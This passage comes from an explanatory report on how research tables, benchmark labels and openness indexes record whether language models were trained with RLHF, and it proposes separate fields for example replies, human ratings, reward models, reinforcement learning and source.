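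The wrong marks did not affect the study's main results, because the researchers correlated the scores with instruction tuning, not RLHF. The correlation was 0.44 for reasoning and −0.50 for language modelling (the ability to predict ordinary text). But no one can use the published table to separate the effects of the two kinds of training, because every model with a known RLHF status is marked as having both or neither. If the FeedME models were marked correctly, the table would include some models with instruction tuning but no RLHF.

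Burnell and colleagues entered a question mark under RLHF for two models from Cohere because they could not determine whether it had been used. This is better than a guess, and a blank or a zero would have suggested that RLHF was not used.

The two tables also seem to differ on an Anthropic model. Both list one from December 2021 with 52 billion parameters and 400 billion training tokens. Burnell and colleagues mark it as trained with RLHF, while *A Survey of Large Language Models* does not. Anthropic described its RLHF assistant in April 2022, so the December date fits its earlier work with prompts. Burnell and colleagues may have had scores for a later version but listed it under the earlier date.

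Naming the stages of training is more informative than a tick, as long as the list is complete. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO for InstructGPT. For Claude 2, it lists only supervised tuning and Constitutional AI, omitting the RLHF that Anthropic had also named. *SALMON* (2023) describes its comparison models in sentences, and notes that Llama 2-Chat's versions up to "RLHF-V4" relied mainly on fine-tuning on selected replies, which a single tick for Llama 2 would not show.

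### Names and prompts in benchmark tables

Many benchmark tables have no column for training, so readers have to infer the training method from the model's name. "Chat" and "instruct" describe what a model is for, not how it was trained. Meta finished Llama 2-Chat with PPO but used DPO for the instruct version of Llama 3.1, and the instruct version of Mistral 7B that Lin and colleagues compared with URIAL had only supervised fine-tuning.

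Similar names can also refer to quite different models. OpenAI's documentation page *davinci-002* describes davinci-002 as a base model "not trained with instruction following", offered as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models. It is easy to confuse with text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned on human feedback. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* correctly explains how text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differ, but shortens their names to "davinci-002" and "davinci-003". A row labelled "davinci-002" in a comparison could therefore refer to either the base model or text-davinci-002.

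A label in a benchmark table can lead readers to credit RLHF with gains that came from supervised fine-tuning. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports scores that GPT-4 gave to models' replies for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.12, and a version fine-tuned on the Alpaca collection of instructions and replies averaged 4.22. The second version had only supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. If a benchmark table listed the two as "base" and "instruct", a reader who took "instruct" to mean RLHF would wrongly credit RLHF with the gain of 2.10 points.

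Alpaca's replies came from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, so human preferences may still have had an indirect influence. But fine-tuning on Dolly, 15,000 examples written by people, also raised the score, to 3.54. Another version, trained on Alpaca's replies without the instructions, reached 4.00. Most of the gap between "base" and "instruct" in this test therefore came from learning what an assistant's reply looks like.

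The choice of prompt can also change the gap between a base model and its tuned version, without any further training. A tuned model can usually answer a bare question, while a base model may need worked examples before it answers. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, Meta's RLHF version of Llama 2 7B beat the base model by 1.57 points when the base model had a plain prompt, but by only 0.14 when it had the URIAL prompt. Both figures are correct, but the first compares the models as a newcomer might use them, and the second compares training with a carefully written prompt. Readers cannot tell which comparison a table makes if it omits the prompts.

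### Base models that have read assistants' conversations

Comparisons of base and tuned models assume that the base model has not learned to be an assistant. This was a fairly safe assumption for GPT-3. Since ChatGPT's release, people have posted many of its replies on the web, where developers collect text for new base models. Even without post-training, a base model that learns to predict those replies is imitating an RLHF model, much as text-davinci-002 may have done through FeedME.

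*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" example of a model before such training, because newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on other models' output. OpenAI says davinci-002's training data ends in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Some GPT-3 text could already have been on the web by then, but there was no mass-market assistant for davinci-002 to imitate.

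The same study also used GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode, in which a model continues a text instead of answering in a chat format. That makes it look like a base model, but the way a user accesses a model doesn't show how it was trained, and the study points out that GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through RLHF.

Assistant text in the base model's data would make post-training look less useful than it is, and prompts more powerful, because the base model would already have some of the behaviour that post-training is meant to add. This might help explain why a Mistral base model did fairly well in Zhao and colleagues' test without any example replies, although other improvements in training data could explain that too. "Cannot be excluded" is a weak finding that doesn't show how much such text a given model was trained on or how much difference it made.

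Using an older model is only a partial solution, because davinci-002 is less capable than current base models. OpenAI has also marked it as deprecated, so researchers may not be able to use it for much longer. When a developer publishes its pretraining data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, researchers can search the data for assistant conversations. They could then compare two base models, trained with and without that text, to measure its effect directly.

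### Tracking whether developers share their feedback data

A table can also record how much of a chatbot's training outsiders can inspect. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) rated 15 projects that offered open alternatives to ChatGPT, marking each as open, partly open or closed on 13 features. Two of these features were RLHF data (the material used for fine-tuning) and RLHF weights (the parameters of the fine-tuned model). Rating them separately is useful because a developer can release a finished model while keeping the judgements that shaped it secret.

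Most of the projects shared their source code and some information about pretraining data, but at best half shared their RLHF data. Liesenfeld and colleagues explain that this data takes a lot of human labour to produce, so its absence holds back small research teams and makes results hard to reproduce. None of the systems had a peer-reviewed paper at the time. Liesenfeld and colleagues also thought some projects stretched the definition of RLHF by replacing human feedback with synthetic data, such as conversations that ChatGPT held with itself.

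Liesenfeld and colleagues had already used the term "RLHF" more loosely. They described their subject as language models with RLHF, yet one of the two projects at the top of their list was built on BLOOMZ and mT0, which *A Survey of Large Language Models* marks as instruction-tuned without RLHF. The "RLHF data" was xP3, a collection of academic tasks for supervised training.

The later online table, Opening Up ChatGPT, has the headings "RL data" and "RL weights" instead, with a note that RL "may refer to RLHF or other forms of fine-tuning". It lists Alpaca's synthetic examples and Dolly's human-written ones as each model's "RL base", although both models learned by imitating them. A tick under "RL data" therefore shows that the fine-tuning data is public, but not that the model was trained with reinforcement learning. Conversely, ChatGPT is in last place, although OpenAI has stated that it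 used RLHF.

By 2024 the table covered 40 text generators, and *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) found that developers still rarely shared the data and methods they used for fine-tuning. Meta, for instance, had reported over a million comparisons for Llama 2 but had not released them. Almost half of the systems would count as open if judged by their weights alone, but only a handful would if judged by instruction tuning.

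An overall openness score can hide the absence of fine-tuning data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse scored 14 features, giving one point for each open one and half a point for each partly open one. A developer that released everything except its fine-tuning data would still score 13 out of 14. They suggest giving that feature more weight when a reader needs to know how the fine-tuning was done.

The project's successor is the European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) announced in February 2025. It also covers models for images, code, video and audio. Its field definitions of December 2025 include "End User Model Data", meaning the data used to train the model that people interact with. No field mentions RLHF or reinforcement learning, either in those definitions or in the database of August 2026. The new name is more accurate, since it no longer suggests that every tuned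 model was trained with reinforcement learning. But a reader who wants to know which method a developer used now has to check the evidence behind the rating.

A developer can also get a favourable rating without disclosing much detail. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, July 2026) explains that the index accepts any of four kinds of disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A developer could meet this standard by naming the collections it used, without releasing any human comparisons or the instructions given to labellers. Blankvoort warns that a model with open data by this standard may still lack the details a particular reader needs.

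One of the index's rules is especially useful for tracing human feedback. If a developer builds on a model that someone else has fine-tuned, the fine-tuning data from every stage has to be public. Under this rule, a developer could not present a model as the product of open example replies alone if an earlier stage had used secret preference data.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has a similar index. According to its *Openness Index Methodology*, the index rates the availability of a model and the transparency of its data and training method, using only what developers have made public. The firm's draft specification gives typical questions, such as whether a reader could train a new model with the same techniques. For a minor update, the firm counts only statements about the new release, though a developer may declare that parts of the training are unchanged. This precaution is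 sensible for RLHF too, because OpenAI's statement that it used RLHF for GPT-4.5, for example, does not establish that it did so for GPT-5.

### What European rules ask developers to document

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. The draft of February 2024, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse analysed, required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of each model, "including its training and testing process". It also required them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, based on a template from the EU's AI Office.

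Reinforcement learning from human feedback is part of the training process, so it would naturally belong in the technical documentation. But the draft did not require developers to publish that documentation, and it exempted models with a free and open licence from producing it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared that companies would call their models open to claim the exemption while keeping their fine-tuning methods secret. They also expected heavy lobbying over the template, because the draft did not define "sufficiently detailed".

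A model's public summary can leave its use of RLHF unclear. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, shows that people contributed to the training data, but not whether their judgements supplied a reward.

### Five fields in place of one

A more useful record would have a separate field for each part of training that "RLHF" combines (example replies, human ratings, a reward model and reinforcement learning) and another for the source. "Ratings" here includes marks, rankings and comparisons. The table below fills in these fields for five models. "None described" means the developer explained the training but did not mention that part. "Not stated" means the explanation is too short to tell.

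| Model | Example replies | Human ratings | Reward model | Reinforcement learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | None | None | None | None | OpenAI's model index |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes, written by people | Yes, to select replies marked 7 out of 7 | None described | None described | OpenAI's model index |
| text-davinci-003 | Not stated | Yes, comparisons | Yes | Yes, PPO | OpenAI's model index; Scale AI for the comparisons |
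| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Yes, whole conversations | Yes, rankings | Yes | Yes, PPO | OpenAI's launch announcement |
| BlenderBot 3 (August 2022) | Yes, conversations and corrections | Probably, to select good replies | None described | None described | The developers' report |

GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and BlenderBot 3 would all have a cross in a single column for RLHF in the narrow sense. Every model except GPT-3 would have a tick if the column covered human feedback of any kind. Either column would be correct, but only the separate fields show that text-davinci-002 and BlenderBot 3 are more like each other than like GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

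Two of the entries are uncertain. Text-davinci-003 was probably trained partly on example replies, but the index does not mention them for this model. The "probably" for BlenderBot 3 is inferred from the size of the FITS data. BlenderBot 3's safety classifier is not a reward model in the sense used here.

Lambert writes that RLHF is growing into a wider field called preference fine-tuning, which also includes methods inspired by DPO. A column with that name would correctly include Llama 3.1, which an RLHF column misclassifies, but it would not distinguish Llama 3.1 from models trained with PPO. The five fields would show the difference, because Llama 3.1 would have "yes" for example replies, ratings and a reward model, and "none described" for reinforcement learning.

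The source field matters most when accounts conflict or change. For Llama 3.1, it would show whether an entry came from Meta's report or from the model card. For text-davinci-002, it would show whether the entry was based on the model index or only on the January 2022 announcement.

Even five fields don't capture some indirect influence, such as when a model imitates replies that an RLHF model wrote. A sixth field recording who or what wrote the imitated text would cover these cases, but the developers of most current models would have to fill it in.
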